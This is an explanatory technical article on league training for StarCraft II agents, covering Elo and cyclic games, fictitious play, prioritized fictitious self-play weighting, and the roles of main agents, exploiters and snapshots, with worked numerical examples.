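# League matchmaking and prioritized fictitious self-play in AlphaStar-style training

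## Why does it matter whom a self-playing agent trains against?

League matchmaking trains a game-playing agent by keeping a population of old and new agents and choosing the learner's opponent from it before each training game. Prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP) is one rule for making that choice. It draws past opponents with probabilities that depend on how often the learner beats them. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) introduced both methods for StarCraft II, a video game in which the choice of opponent turned out to matter a great deal.

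StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game that people mostly play one against one. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg) with different units and buildings, gathers resources, raises an army, and loses when all their buildings are destroyed. Players see only what their own units can see, so they have to scout or guess what their opponent is doing. Strategies counter one another. DeepMind's 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, likens three Protoss units, the Void Ray, the Stalker and the Immortal, to rock, paper and scissors.

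AlphaStar is DeepMind's agent for StarCraft II. It has a separate neural network for each race, trained first to imitate human games and then by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with wins as the reward. In 2019 it reached Grandmaster, the top league of the public ladder, and was rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players.

### Self-play and the ladder of skill

Self-play means training an agent on games against its own current version. Researchers at IBM used it in 1992 for the backgammon program TD-Gammon, and AlphaZero later used it to reach superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go. Self-play needs no teacher, and the opponent improves as fast as the learner.

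The method suits games in which skill is transitive: if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. All players then stand on one ladder, and a version that beats its predecessor has also passed every version before that. The Elo rating system puts numbers on the rungs. Each player i has a rating r_i, and the predicted chance that A beats B depends only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(r_A − r_B)/400))

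A player rated 1,700 should therefore beat one rated 1,500 in about 76 per cent of games. After each game both ratings move in proportion to the surprise. With the common step size of 32, the stronger player gains about 8 points for winning and drops about 24 for losing. (Vinyals and colleagues print the formula for AlphaStar's internal ratings with e in place of 10. Read literally, a 200-point gap there means only 62 per cent, so those gaps do not compare directly with chess ratings.)

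The formula also shows why an opponent of equal strength, which self-play keeps supplying, makes a good training partner. If an agent already wins 99 per cent of its games against an opponent, a small improvement in skill raises its win rate about 25 times less than it would in an even match. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about gradients, the signals from which a neural network learns: they vanish when the opponent is much weaker.

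### When the ladder bends into a circle

Now suppose the game is rock-paper-scissors and the agent mostly plays rock. Its copy does too, so training pushes the agent towards paper. Once it plays paper, training pushes it towards scissors, and then back to rock. Every new version beats the last one, yet after three steps the agent is where it started. A game like this is called non-transitive, and the agent's failure is called forgetting, because the version that plays scissors can no longer beat rock, though the previous version could.

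DeepMind describes another way an agent can forget strategies in StarCraft II. Some strategies are easier to improve than others, so the agent concentrates on those. The ones it neglects do worse and worse when it tries them, so it drops them, even though they might have been good with practice.

Elo ratings cannot represent a cycle like the one in rock, paper, scissors. All three moves end up with the same rating, so the formula predicts an even match between any two of them, although the winner is certain. The same problem occurs outside toy games. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) looked at three Go programs: a version of AlphaGo with a value network, a version with a policy network, and an older program called Zen. The value version beat the policy version in 70 per cent of games, the policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version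 in 60 per cent. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues proved in a 2019 paper that every symmetric zero-sum game, where both sides have the same options and one side's gain is the other's loss, is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. Write φ(v, w) for the advantage of agent v over agent w, so that φ(w, v) = −φ(v, w). The game is transitive if some rating function f gives φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w) for every pair. It is cyclic if every agent's advantage averages to zero over all opponents, so that wins against some must come with losses against others. The two parts can be separated by taking f(v) to be v's average advantage over the whole population and subtracting f(v) − f(w) from each φ(v, w), which leaves the cyclic part.

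In an example league of three players who meet equally often, A beats B in 90 of 100 games, B beats C in 90, and C beats A in 60. A's average score, in percentage points above 50%, is (0 + 40 − 10)/3 = +10, where the 0 is A's score against itself. B's average is 0 and C's is −10.

| Pairing | Actual win rate | Points above even | Transitive part | Cyclic part | Elo prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
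| A against B | 90% | +40 | +10 | +30 | 60% |
| B against C | 90% | +40 | +10 | +30 | 60% |
| C against A | 60% | +10 | −20 | +30 | 30% |

The cyclic column is pure rock-paper-scissors, and here it is larger than anything in the transitive column. Elo ratings fitted to these results put A about 72 points above B and B about 72 above C, which makes A a clear favourite over C even though A loses to C. Elo averages the log-odds of winning instead of the win rate, but it still keeps only the transitive part.

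Adding players leaves more room for cycles. Among n players there are n(n − 1)/2 pairings, but ratings can account for only n − 1 independent numbers. The remaining (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 describe the cyclic part. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) gives this dimension. For three players it is one number, the 30 in the table. For the almost 900 players that AlphaStar's training produced, it is about 400,000 numbers, though many of them may be close to zero.

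"Transitive" also has a stricter meaning in this theorem than in ordinary speech. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each in 60 games of 100. A is plainly the best player, and the results contain no cycle. But on the Elo scale, two 60 per cent steps should add up to 69 per cent, and under the theorem this mismatch counts as cyclic. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games are often transitive in the ordinary sense but not additive. A poor Elo fit on its own is therefore weak evidence that strategies form cycles.

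### Being hard to beat

If no agent beats all others, we need another definition of "best", and we can take one from game theory. We can score a win in rock-paper-scissors as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0.

A best response is the strategy that does best against a given opponent. Paper is the best response to an agent that always plays rock, and it gains 1 per game. Paper is also the best response to an agent that plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, but it gains only 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per game on average. The best response's average gain is the agent's exploitability. (For a pair of strategies, researchers often add up the gains available to both sides, which doubles the figure when both sides use the same strategy.) An agent that plays each move a third of the time has an exploitability of zero, because no strategy beats it on average. This even mixture is the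 game's Nash equilibrium.

Two agents can have the same rating even if one is completely exploitable and the other can't be exploited at all. In a pool with equal numbers of rock, paper and scissors players, an agent that always plays rock breaks even, and so does one that mixes the three moves evenly, so their ratings are the same. But an opponent trying to exploit them would win every game against the rock player and gain no advantage over the mixer. Exploitability is easy to work out by hand in rock-paper-scissors. In StarCraft II, nobody can compute a best response, so researchers estimate exploitability by training an adversary against the agent and measuring how well it does.

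### Playing against the past

One remedy for circling is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in a 1949 RAND Corporation report and published in 1951. Each player responds to the opponent's whole record so far, weighting every past move equally, whereas in naive self-play each player responds only to the opponent's latest version. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that in any finite two-player zero-sum game the averages converge to the value of the game, the result that each side can guarantee itself. The guarantee does not extend much further. Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, notes that Lloyd Shapley later found a non-zero-sum game with three moves per player in which the averages never settle.

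Suppose both players follow this procedure in rock-paper-scissors, opening with rock and switching to the new move whenever two tie for best. They play rock once, paper twice, scissors three times, then rock three times, paper three times, and so on. After twelve rounds, each has played four rocks, five papers and three scissors, and a best response to that mixture gains 1/12 per game. After t rounds the gain is exactly 1/t, so the average approaches the equilibrium. The current move, however, keeps cycling, and anyone who could predict it would win every time.

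The proof therefore applies only to the average of everything a player has done, not to the latest version. The guarantee can also be slow to take effect. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), a textbook treatment, notes that the number of rounds needed can grow exponentially.

Brown's procedure needs an exact best response at every round, which is impractical in a large game. Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, replaced it with an approximate best response that an agent learns by reinforcement learning against its opponents' average play. A second learner tracks the agent's own average play by imitating its past behaviour. They tested this method, fictitious self-play (FSP), on simplified poker. In one version of the last betting round of Texas Hold'em, FSP's exploitability fell to 0.11 after 30 seconds of training, while a variant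 that worked through every state of the game was still above 0.26 after 300 seconds. They left open whether FSP is guaranteed to converge when each round gets only a finite amount of computation.

Later work mostly uses a simpler method, described in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024). The trainer saves frozen copies of the agent, called snapshots, and draws each opponent from them with equal probability. Vinyals and colleagues also call this FSP. The method is convenient, but it makes it easy to forget that the convergence guarantee applies to the mixture of all snapshots. Robinson's proof does not cover the newest agent alone, so a team that enters only that agent in a competition does not have the guarantee.

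Equal probability also has a more practical drawback. An improving learner soon beats most of its old snapshots nearly every time, and Vinyals and colleagues say that FSP wastes many games on them. If an agent reliably beats 880 of 900 snapshots, it learns almost nothing from about 98 of every 100 games. Worse, if one snapshot beats the agent every time and the agent always beats the rest, its average win rate is still 99.9 per cent, so training for the average gives it little incentive to fix that weakness. DeepMind reports that FSP was not enough to produce strong agents in StarCraft II. PFSP keeps the snapshots but changes how often the agent plays each one.

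An agent's opponents affect its rating as well as what it learns. In a pool of one rock, one paper and one scissors player, adding a second scissors player raises rock's rating above the others, though rock plays exactly as before and paper still beats it every time. Does a higher rating then mean that an agent is more robust, meaning harder to beat even for an opponent trying to exploit it?

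## How does prioritized fictitious self-play choose opponents?

Before each game, a matchmaking program that uses PFSP looks up how often the learner, A, beats each candidate. It applies a weighting function f to every win rate and draws one opponent at random in proportion to the results. Vinyals and colleagues give the chance of drawing opponent B as

P(B) = f(P[A beats B]) / Σ_C f(P[A beats C])

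where the sum runs over all candidates C. The function f can be anything that takes a number between 0 and 1 and returns zero or more. If f is constant, every candidate has the same chance and the rule reduces to FSP.

AlphaStar's default weighting function was f_hard(x) = (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's win rate against the opponent. The weight ranges from 0 for an opponent that always loses to the agent to 1 for one that always wins. The exponent p, any positive number, sets how strongly the sampling favours harder opponents. If one snapshot beats the agent in 80 per cent of games and another does so in 40 per cent, the agent meets the harder one twice as often when p = 1, four times as often when p = 2, and about 1.4 times as often when p = 1/2.

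The alternative was f_var(x) = x(1 − x), which peaks at a win rate of 50 per cent and falls to zero at 0 and 100 per cent. "Var" stands for variance, because x(1 − x) is the variance of the result if a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Under the Elo formula, f_var also favours the opponents against whom a small gain in skill raises the win rate most, because that rise is proportional to x(1 − x).

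DeepMind used f_hard for the main agents, the ones meant for use, and for the league exploiters, which look for strategies that beat the whole league. It used f_var for struggling main agents and for the main exploiters, which train only to beat the main agents.

### One hard opponent among a hundred easy ones

Suppose the agent can meet 100 snapshots that it beats in 95 per cent of games and one exploiter that it beats in 10 per cent. With f_hard at p = 1, each snapshot has weight 0.05 and the exploiter has weight 0.9. The agent therefore plays the exploiter in 0.9/(100 × 0.05 + 0.9), or about 15 per cent, of its games.

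| Weighting | Weight of each snapshot | Weight of the exploiter | Exploiter's share of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (FSP) | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| f_hard, p = 1/2 | 0.224 | 0.949 | 4% |
| f_hard, p = 1 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 15% |
| f_hard, p = 2 | 0.0025 | 0.81 | 76% |
| f_var | 0.0475 | 0.09 | 2% |

Under f_hard, the agent plays no games against opponents it beats every time. Vinyals and colleagues say the same of all opponents the agent already beats, but it can still face those that sometimes win. At p = 1 in this example, 85 per cent of games go to snapshots that the agent beats 19 times out of 20, because there are so many of them.

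For the same reason, the exploiter's share falls as the league grows, so a value of p that concentrates training well early on can spread it thinly later. Increasing the number of such snapshots from 100 to 899, which makes the league about as large as AlphaStar's, reduces the share to 2 per cent at p = 1 and 26 per cent at p = 2.

### From the average to the worst case

Vinyals and colleagues say that f_hard approximates max–min optimization, whereas FSP maximizes the average win rate. A max–min agent maximizes its lowest win rate against any opponent.

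A change might raise the agent's win rate against the exploiter from 10 to 50 per cent but lower its win rate against each snapshot from 95 to 94 per cent. The agent's average over all 101 opponents then falls from 94.2 to 93.6 per cent, so FSP training pushes against the change. With f_hard at p = 1, the agent's win rate rises by 40 points in the 15 per cent of games it plays against the exploiter and falls by one point in the other 85 per cent. The net gain is about 5 points, so training pushes towards the change.

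A little calculus shows how p moves the goal from the average to the worst case. Write ℓ_i = 1 − x_i for the agent's loss rate against opponent i, and ∇x_i for the direction in which changing the network's parameters raises its win rate against i fastest. PFSP draws opponent i in proportion to ℓ_i^p, so the average training step points along

Σ_i ℓ_i^p ∇x_i = −∇ [ Σ_i ℓ_i^(p+1) / (p + 1) ]

The agent minimises the sum of its loss rates, each raised to the power p + 1. At p = 0 this is the plain sum, which is what FSP minimises. At p = 1 it is the sum of squares, so a loss rate of 90 per cent contributes 324 times as much to the sum as one of 5 per cent. As p grows, the largest loss rate dominates the sum, and in the limit the agent minimises only that rate.

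The max–min interpretation is therefore sound, but the quality of the approximation depends on p. The interpretation also covers only opponents in the league. An agent could have a decent win rate against each of 900 stored players and still lose to a strategy that none of them uses.

### When the hardest opponent is too hard

Concentrating on hard opponents wastes games if the agent can't yet beat them. At p = 2, the agent in the example plays 76 per cent of its games against the exploiter and loses nine in ten of them. If it never won, the exploiter's share would rise to 80 per cent, and all of those games would end in a reward of −1. Reinforcement learning compares better and worse outcomes, so the agent learns almost nothing from a long run of identical losses.

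This is the reason for f_var. Consider a main exploiter that has just started training and can play five versions of a main agent, from the newest to the oldest:

| Exploiter's win rate against this version | Share under FSP | Share under f_hard, p = 2 | Share under f_var |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 33% | 0% |
| 2% | 20% | 32% | 4% |
| 10% | 20% | 27% | 20% |
| 50% | 20% | 8% | 56% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.3% | 20% |

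Under f_hard, the exploiter would spend nearly two thirds of its games on versions it almost never beats. Under f_var, it would spend more than half on the version at its own level, and as it improves, those games shift towards the newest version. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) treats PFSP as a curriculum, a way of deciding what a learner should practise next.

DI-engine, an open-source reinforcement learning library, contains a version of AlphaStar's league that uses win rate to define a "struggling" main agent. In *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, the league checks a main agent's win rate against another main agent before the two play. If the rate is 30 per cent or less, the library's usual threshold, the agent instead plays a past snapshot of that opponent, drawn with f_var weights.

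f_var has a cost of its own. It gives the dangerous exploiter in the earlier example only 2 per cent of games, hardly more than FSP does. An opponent that the agent has never beaten gets no games at all, so training games alone would not show when that opponent had become beatable.

### Why PFSP does not find the Nash equilibrium

Zhang and colleagues class PFSP as a meta-strategy solver, a procedure that takes the payoff matrix and returns the proportions in which to sample opponents. A program that computes a Nash equilibrium of the matrix can also serve as the solver, but it will usually return different proportions. It uses the win rates between all pairs of players, while PFSP uses only the learner's row of the matrix, which contains its win rates against each opponent.

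In an uneven version of rock-paper-scissors, for example, rock might beat scissors in 90 per cent of games, paper beat rock in 70 per cent and scissors beat paper in 60 per cent, with even odds when both sides choose the same move. The Nash equilibrium is to play rock 1/7 of the time, paper 4/7 and scissors 2/7. Against that mixture, rock wins (1 × 50 + 4 × 30 + 2 × 90)/7 = 50 per cent of games, as do paper and scissors.

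Suppose an agent that plays exactly this mixture trains against three snapshots, one for each pure move. It wins half its games against each of them. Both f_var and f_hard, with any p, therefore give the snapshots equal weight, and PFSP samples each a third of the time. Against an even mixture of the three, rock wins 56.7 per cent of games, paper 53.3 and scissors 40. The agent is therefore rewarded for playing more rock and less scissors, which moves it away from the equilibrium.

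If the trainer had sampled the snapshots in the equilibrium proportions instead, every move would have had a 50 per cent win rate. The agent would have gained nothing by moving away from the equilibrium strategy or by returning to it.

A larger p makes PFSP pull the agent back toward an even mix of rock, paper and scissors after a smaller drift. As the agent plays more rock, the paper snapshot beats it more often and gains weight, which makes rock less rewarding. A large p does not stop the agent from leaving the even mix, because equal win rates give equal weights at any p.

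The sum of powers from the max–min argument tells us where the agent ends up if it learns in small steps, the win rates are exact and the three snapshots stay its only opponents:

| p | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Win rate of the best response to this mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (FSP) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| 1 | 42% | 58% | 0% | 58% |
| 2 | 34% | 66% | 0% | 57% |
| 10 | 19% | 62% | 19% | 52% |
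| Limit of large p | 14% | 57% | 29% | 50% |

Raising p makes the agent less exploitable here, and its play approaches the equilibrium as p grows. But at p = 1 or 2 it never plays scissors, and an opponent that always plays paper beats it in 57 or 58 per cent of games.

The first row makes FSP look worse than it would in a real league, which would keep adding snapshots of the agent itself. Robinson's convergence proof requires equal weights, so it does not cover PFSP, even for the mixture of all snapshots. DeepMind gave up that guarantee to make better use of training games.

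### Where the win rates come from

These calculations use exact win rates. In practice, trainers estimate them from a limited number of games while the agent keeps changing. An estimate from only a few recent games is noisy, but including more games brings in results from older versions of the agent.

DI-engine gives older results less weight. Its payoff code, *Source code for ding.league.shared_payoff*, multiplies a pair's whole record by a decay factor before adding each new game. The example settings in DI-engine's *one vs one league* set this factor to 0.99, so a result loses half its weight after 69 more games between the same two players. The code also returns a win rate of 50 per cent until the decayed game count reaches eight. Eight games add up to only 7.7 after decay, so the first estimate based on results appears after the ninth.

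As a side effect, the placeholder speeds up the estimate of a new opponent's strength. Suppose a newcomer joins the 101 opponents in the earlier example, and the agent would beat it 95 per cent of the time. At p = 2 its weight should be 0.0025, but the placeholder gives it 0.25, a hundred times as much. The agent therefore plays 19 per cent of its games against the newcomer until the code has a real estimate.

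After that point, if bad luck makes an opponent look harder than it is, f_hard gives it more games, which correct the estimate, but an opponent that looks too easy gets fewer games, so the error lasts. For example, an agent that really wins 95 per cent of games against a new opponent has a 63 per cent chance of winning the first nine. If it does, its estimated win rate is 100 per cent and the opponent's weight under f_hard is zero, so PFSP will not draw that opponent again.

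If the agent later forgets how to beat that opponent, no PFSP game will reveal it. DI-engine's decay does not help, because it changes a pair's record only when those two players meet again.

AlphaStar had extra machinery for this. Separate evaluator programs played games to supplement the payoff estimates, so the coordinator that arranged matches did not depend on training games alone. Other teams have found cheaper remedies:

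- McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026), in *FootsiesGym*, trained a PFSP agent for a simple fighting game. They re-measured its win rates in dedicated evaluation games at the same intervals at which they saved snapshots, and smoothed the results with a moving average. When a new snapshot replaced an old one, its win rate started again at 50 per cent.
- *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) uses f_var and the last 32 games against each opponent. It estimates the win rate under a uniform prior, which amounts to adding one imaginary win and one imaginary loss. An agent that has won all 32 games gets an estimate of 33/34, or 97 per cent, so the opponent's weight stays above zero. The method also mixes in a 10 per cent uniform share, which guarantees every opponent some games.

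Evaluation games use computing time without training the agent, and choosing some opponents uniformly at random means some training games are against opponents from which the agent probably has little left to learn. But both methods protect against win-rate estimates that stay out of date. *AgilePE* (2026), which trains drones to pursue and evade each other, samples past strategies in proportion to the current policy's failure rate against them, which is equivalent to p = 1. It computes the priorities from the policy's initial win rate against each candidate. This takes little computing time, but the estimates become less accurate as the policy learns unless the trainer repeats the measurement.

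### Draws and vanishing weights

The PFSP formula uses the probability that A beats B, so, taken literally, it treats a draw as a loss. If two players always draw, each has a win rate of zero against the other, and f_hard gives each the maximum weight as an opponent. DI-engine counts a draw as half a win, which gives the same players a win rate of 50 per cent and, at p = 2, a quarter of the maximum weight.

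Counting a draw as half a win also fits AlphaStar's rewards, which were +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The average reward is then one less than twice the win rate, so raising one raises the other. How draws are counted makes little difference when they are rare, but it can matter a good deal in a game like the one McDonald and colleagues used, where both sides get zero if a match runs out of time.

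The formula is also undefined when every weight is zero, because it divides zero by zero. With f_hard, this happens when the agent has won every recorded game against every candidate. With f_var, it also happens when the agent has lost every game. The natural fallback is to sample uniformly until at least one weight is nonzero.

DI-engine has such a fallback, but it covers only one of these cases. The sampling function in *ding.league.algorithm* returns equal probabilities when all the win rates are zero. This prevents division by zero under f_var when an agent loses to everyone. It is unnecessary under f_hard, where the weights would all be 1. If all the win rates are 100 per cent, the function still divides by a total weight of zero and produces no valid probabilities. This is rare because new snapshots have a placeholder win rate of 50 per cent, which keeps the total above zero. Checking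 whether the weights, rather than the win rates, add up to zero would cover both cases.

### Which exponent?

DeepMind's paper does not give a single value for p. In its main text, the sampling probabilities are proportional to each opponent's win rate against the agent (p = 1), but its Methods section allows any positive number. *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar* (2021) presents a small-scale version of AlphaStar built from the paper and the pseudocode DeepMind released with it. This version includes linear and squared weights (p = 1 and p = 2), f_var, and a capped linear weight, which stops rising once an opponent is hard enough. The cap limits how many games go to a nearly unbeatable opponent. With a cap of 0.5, the exploiter in the earlier example would get 9 per cent of games instead of 15.

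DI-engine uses the squared weight for both main agents and league exploiters. McDonald and colleagues chose p = 1/2, which favours hard opponents much less strongly. An opponent that the agent beats 10 per cent of the time gets 324 times as many games as one it beats 95 per cent of the time under the squared weight, but about four times as many under the square root.

The gentler exponent suits a small pool better. McDonald and colleagues kept only 16 snapshots. If 15 of them were easy and one was hard, with the same win rates as before, p = 1/2 would give the hard one 22 per cent of the snapshot games, against 6 per cent under FSP. The squared weight would give it 96 per cent and leave the other 15 almost unused. But the agent played only a fifth of its games against snapshots and the rest against its current self, so with p = 1/2 the hard opponent would have appeared in about 4 per cent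 of all games.

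## What do main agents, exploiters and frozen snapshots do?

PFSP can only choose opponents already in the league, so DeepMind trained some agents purely to supply new ones and kept frozen copies of those agents.

### The league as DeepMind ran it

For each of the three races, DeepMind trained one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, which makes twelve learning agents. Each started as a copy of the network that imitates human games in its race. They trained for 44 days, saving snapshots as they went, and produced almost 900 players. Vinyals and colleagues give these rules:

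| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Opponents | 35% self-play; 50% PFSP against all snapshots; 15% PFSP against forgotten main players and past main exploiters | Current main agents, or their snapshots while the exploiter is too weak | All snapshots, chosen by PFSP |
| Saves a snapshot | Every 2 billion steps | When it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | When it beats every player in the league in more than 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
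| Resets to the human-imitating network | Never | After every snapshot | After a snapshot, with a 25% chance |

A step is one decision by the agent. Agents observe the game every 370 milliseconds on average, so a ten-minute game takes about 1,600 steps, and 2 billion steps are roughly a million such games.

"Self-play" is slightly broader here than usual because the current main agents of all three races play one another. The Protoss agent, for example, also plays the newest Terran and Zerg agents. The 15 per cent share goes to games against old main players that the agent can no longer beat and against past main exploiters. If the agent has no trouble with either group, those games go to self-play, which then makes up half the total.

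Each learning agent used 32 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. Half of them computed the agent's moves in 16,000 simultaneous games, and the other half updated its network from the results. The twelve learning agents used 384 TPUs in total. Nine of these agents were exploiters, so three quarters of the hardware trained agents that DeepMind never meant to enter on the ladder. The coordinator arranged matches, kept the payoff matrix and reset the exploiters.

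### How snapshots accumulate

A snapshot keeps a strategy available after the agent that found it has moved on. It is also a fixed standard, so any fall in a main agent's true win rate against it must come from a change in the main agent. Snapshots need little storage. A player needs 55 million network weights, so 900 snapshots take up about 200 gigabytes at 32-bit precision.

One main agent saved snapshot number 40 on day 20, so main agents saved about two snapshots a day. This fits the interval of 2 billion steps between snapshots, since each agent trained on about 50,000 steps per second.

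Judging roughly from the same rate, most exploiter snapshots probably entered the league because time ran out, not because the exploiter reached its 70 per cent target. If exploiters trained as fast as the main agents and always ran into their time limits, 44 days would produce 264 snapshots of main agents, 132 of main exploiters and 528 of league exploiters, 924 in total. Every exploiter that reached its target early would raise the total, but the actual total was almost 900.

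That is unsurprising for league exploiters, which must beat every player, including the newest main agents, to reach their target. But it means that a snapshot doesn't prove that the exploiter found an exploit. Many snapshots may be of mediocre players, and PFSP gives these few games once the main agent beats them reliably.

DeepMind's released pseudocode seems to differ from the paper on some of these rules. The evidence is second-hand: *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar*, which draws on both documents, departs from the paper on these points:

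- A main exploiter switches to easier opponents when it wins 10 per cent of its games or fewer. The paper puts the threshold at 20 per cent.
- All agents, including main agents, save a snapshot when their win rate against past players exceeds 70 per cent, or after about 4 billion steps.
- Main agents use squared PFSP weights, while league exploiters use linear weights with a cap. The paper gives both types f_hard, which has no cap.

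The reimplementers may have introduced some of these changes themselves, since they altered many settings to suit a smaller computer. DeepMind's results fit the paper's timing of snapshots better. Reaching snapshot 40 by day 20 at 4 billion steps per snapshot would have required more than 90,000 steps per second, unless the main agent kept passing the 70 per cent mark early.

The paper's rule for main exploiters is also ambiguous. They use PFSP over the main agents' snapshots "half of the time, and if" their chance of winning is below 20 per cent. This probably means that an exploiter below that threshold plays snapshots in half its games and the current main agent in the rest. Both mini-AlphaStar and DI-engine instead match such an exploiter against snapshots every time.

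### The life of an exploit

Suppose the Protoss main agent has learned to build up its economy first and leave its base thinly defended for the first few minutes. The other main agents use a similar strategy, so none of them exploits this weakness.

A main exploiter now resets to the human-imitating network. Like human players, that network sometimes rushes, which means it attacks very early but is weaker later in the game. The exploiter loses most of its games against the main agent, but its rushes occasionally win, so reinforcement learning makes it rush more often. While it wins less than 20 per cent of these games, it also practises against older snapshots of the main agents, selected using f_var to be near its own level. After some hours of training, its rush beats the current Protoss agent nine times out of ten.

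The main agent has learned nothing from these losses, because it trains only against main agents and snapshots, never against an exploiter that is still learning. It can start to learn a defence only when the exploiter saves a snapshot, which may take until the limit of 4 billion steps, or about a day. If the rush works only against Protoss, the exploiter will have to reach that limit, because its 70 per cent target covers the main agents of all three races.

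Once the snapshot is in the league, PFSP raises its share of the main agent's games. The table below assumes squared weights and a main agent that beats each of 300 other snapshots 90 per cent of the time. Of those snapshots, 40 are past main exploiters. For the 15 per cent share, the table follows DI-engine, which first checks whether any past main exploiter beats the agent in more than 70 per cent of games. If one does, DI-engine picks the opponent from the past main exploiters.

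| Stage | Main agent's win rate against the rush | Share of games from the 50% PFSP part | Share from the 15% part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot enters the league | 10% | 10.6% | 10.0% | 21% |
| The main agent starts to defend | 40% | 5.4% | 0% | 5% |
| The defence usually holds | 70% | 1.5% | 0% | 1.5% |
| The defence is routine | 90% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| The main agent later forgets it | 25% | 7.9% | 8.8% | 17% |

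At first, one game in five is against a single snapshot out of 301. The other four discourage the agent from building heavy defences in every game, which would stop the rush but leave it behind opponents that spend the same resources on their economy. The best solution is to scout, and to defend heavily only when a rush is coming.

As the main agent's defence improves, the snapshot's share of matches falls. Once the main agent handles the rush as well as it handles other strategies, it meets that snapshot no more often than it would under FSP. The snapshot stays in the league, so if the main agent drifts back to thin defences ten days later, its win rate against the snapshot falls and the snapshot's share rises again, provided the coordinator's win-rate estimate is up to date.

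The 15 per cent share speeds this up. In the first row it nearly doubles the number of games against the rush, because the share is spread over a dangerous exploiter and 40 other snapshots instead of 300. This matters more as the league grows and ordinary PFSP games are spread over more snapshots.

Real forgetting is hard to distinguish from ordinary difficulty. When no past exploiter is dangerous, DI-engine checks the snapshots of one randomly chosen main agent and counts any win rate below 70 per cent as forgetting. But an agent beats its own latest snapshot only a little more than half the time, so this test will nearly always find forgetting, and the 15 per cent of games reserved for past exploiters and forgotten snapshots will rarely go to self-play.

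The library contains an inactive function that would help. It works back from the newest snapshot, discarding each one that is at least as hard to beat as the one before it, and stops at the first that is easier. Suppose an agent's win rates against six snapshots, from oldest to newest, are 95, 90, 60, 80, 65 and 52 per cent. The function discards the last two, which are hard because they are recent. It keeps the third, where the 60 per cent win rate suggests forgetting because the agent does better against the next snapshot.

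A frozen snapshot that rushes tests the main agent against only one version of the attack. The main agent may learn when and where that snapshot strikes and still lose to a rush that comes thirty seconds earlier. The snapshot cannot adapt to expose this weakness, so another exploiter has to find it.

### Why a fragile strategy makes a useful opponent

The exploiter's rush may be a poor strategy overall, since any opponent that expects it might win easily. An exploiter that does nothing else would not rank high on the public ladder. DeepMind compares exploiters to friends who help a player practise, because they try to expose one opponent's flaws rather than beat every possible opponent.

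In rock-paper-scissors terms, a main agent that plays too much rock needs an exploiter that plays paper, even though scissors would beat that exploiter every time. Requiring the exploiter to be robust would push it towards an even mixture of the three moves. That mixture only breaks even against rock, so it would not push the main agent to change.

AlphaStar's payoff matrix suggests that many of its exploiters were specialists of this kind. David Choi, who worked on AlphaStar at DeepMind, reports in his 2020 thesis that about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles among the Protoss players included an exploiter, while only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. A cycle counted only if each player beat the next at least 70 per cent of the time.

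If a third of the almost 900 players were Protoss, they could form at most about 1.1 million distinct cycles of three, so the larger number must include repeats or cover more players. Either way, cycles were rare among main agents. With two snapshots a day, the Protoss main agent would have produced about 88 players, enough for about 110,000 possible trios. Fewer than one in 500 of those trios formed a cycle, so successive main agents could almost be ranked in a single order.

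Main exploiters and league exploiters look for different weaknesses. A main exploiter's rush may work only because the current main agents defend thinly, and dozens of older snapshots might stop it. A league exploiter trains against all the snapshots, so it looks for strategies that none of them can beat, which Vinyals and colleagues call global blind spots.

Self-play is bad at revealing gaps in a player's strategy because both sides share them. For example, the Banshee is a Terran aircraft that can turn invisible. If no player in the league uses invisible Banshees, preparing for them uses resources without winning any extra games, so main agents learn not to. Once a league exploiter learns to use them and saves a snapshot, the gap shows up in the payoff matrix as main agents' losses to that snapshot.

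Like main agents, league exploiters use PFSP against the whole league. But they have no self-play and no games reserved for forgotten opponents, and they sometimes reset. No main exploiter trains against them either, so they can keep a strategy with an obvious counter for longer than a main agent could.

### Why exploiters start over

Once the main agents have learned to stop a rush, the exploiter that found it needs a new strategy but has difficulty finding one. Choi gives the Banshee as an example. To use it well, a player has to scout the opponent, construct the right series of buildings, produce the aircraft, research the technology that makes it invisible, and fly it carefully. Leaving out any one of these steps works worse than not using the Banshee at all. An exploiter that has spent a day perfecting a rush would therefore get worse results for a long time before the new strategy succeeded,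 and reinforcement learning steers away from worse results.

Resetting an exploiter to the human-imitating network restores the variety it has lost. That network can build every unit in the game and varies its play between games, so the exploiter again has many passable strategies to improve. If the main agents now defend against rushes, rushing no longer works and training is more likely to develop a different strategy, but if they defend against only one version of the rush, the reset exploiter may find another version.

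Exploiters varied their armies more than main agents did. Vinyals and colleagues tracked which units the Protoss agents built during training and found that exploiters moved quickly through different combinations, while main agents did not. The unit data do not show how many of these combinations exposed a weakness.

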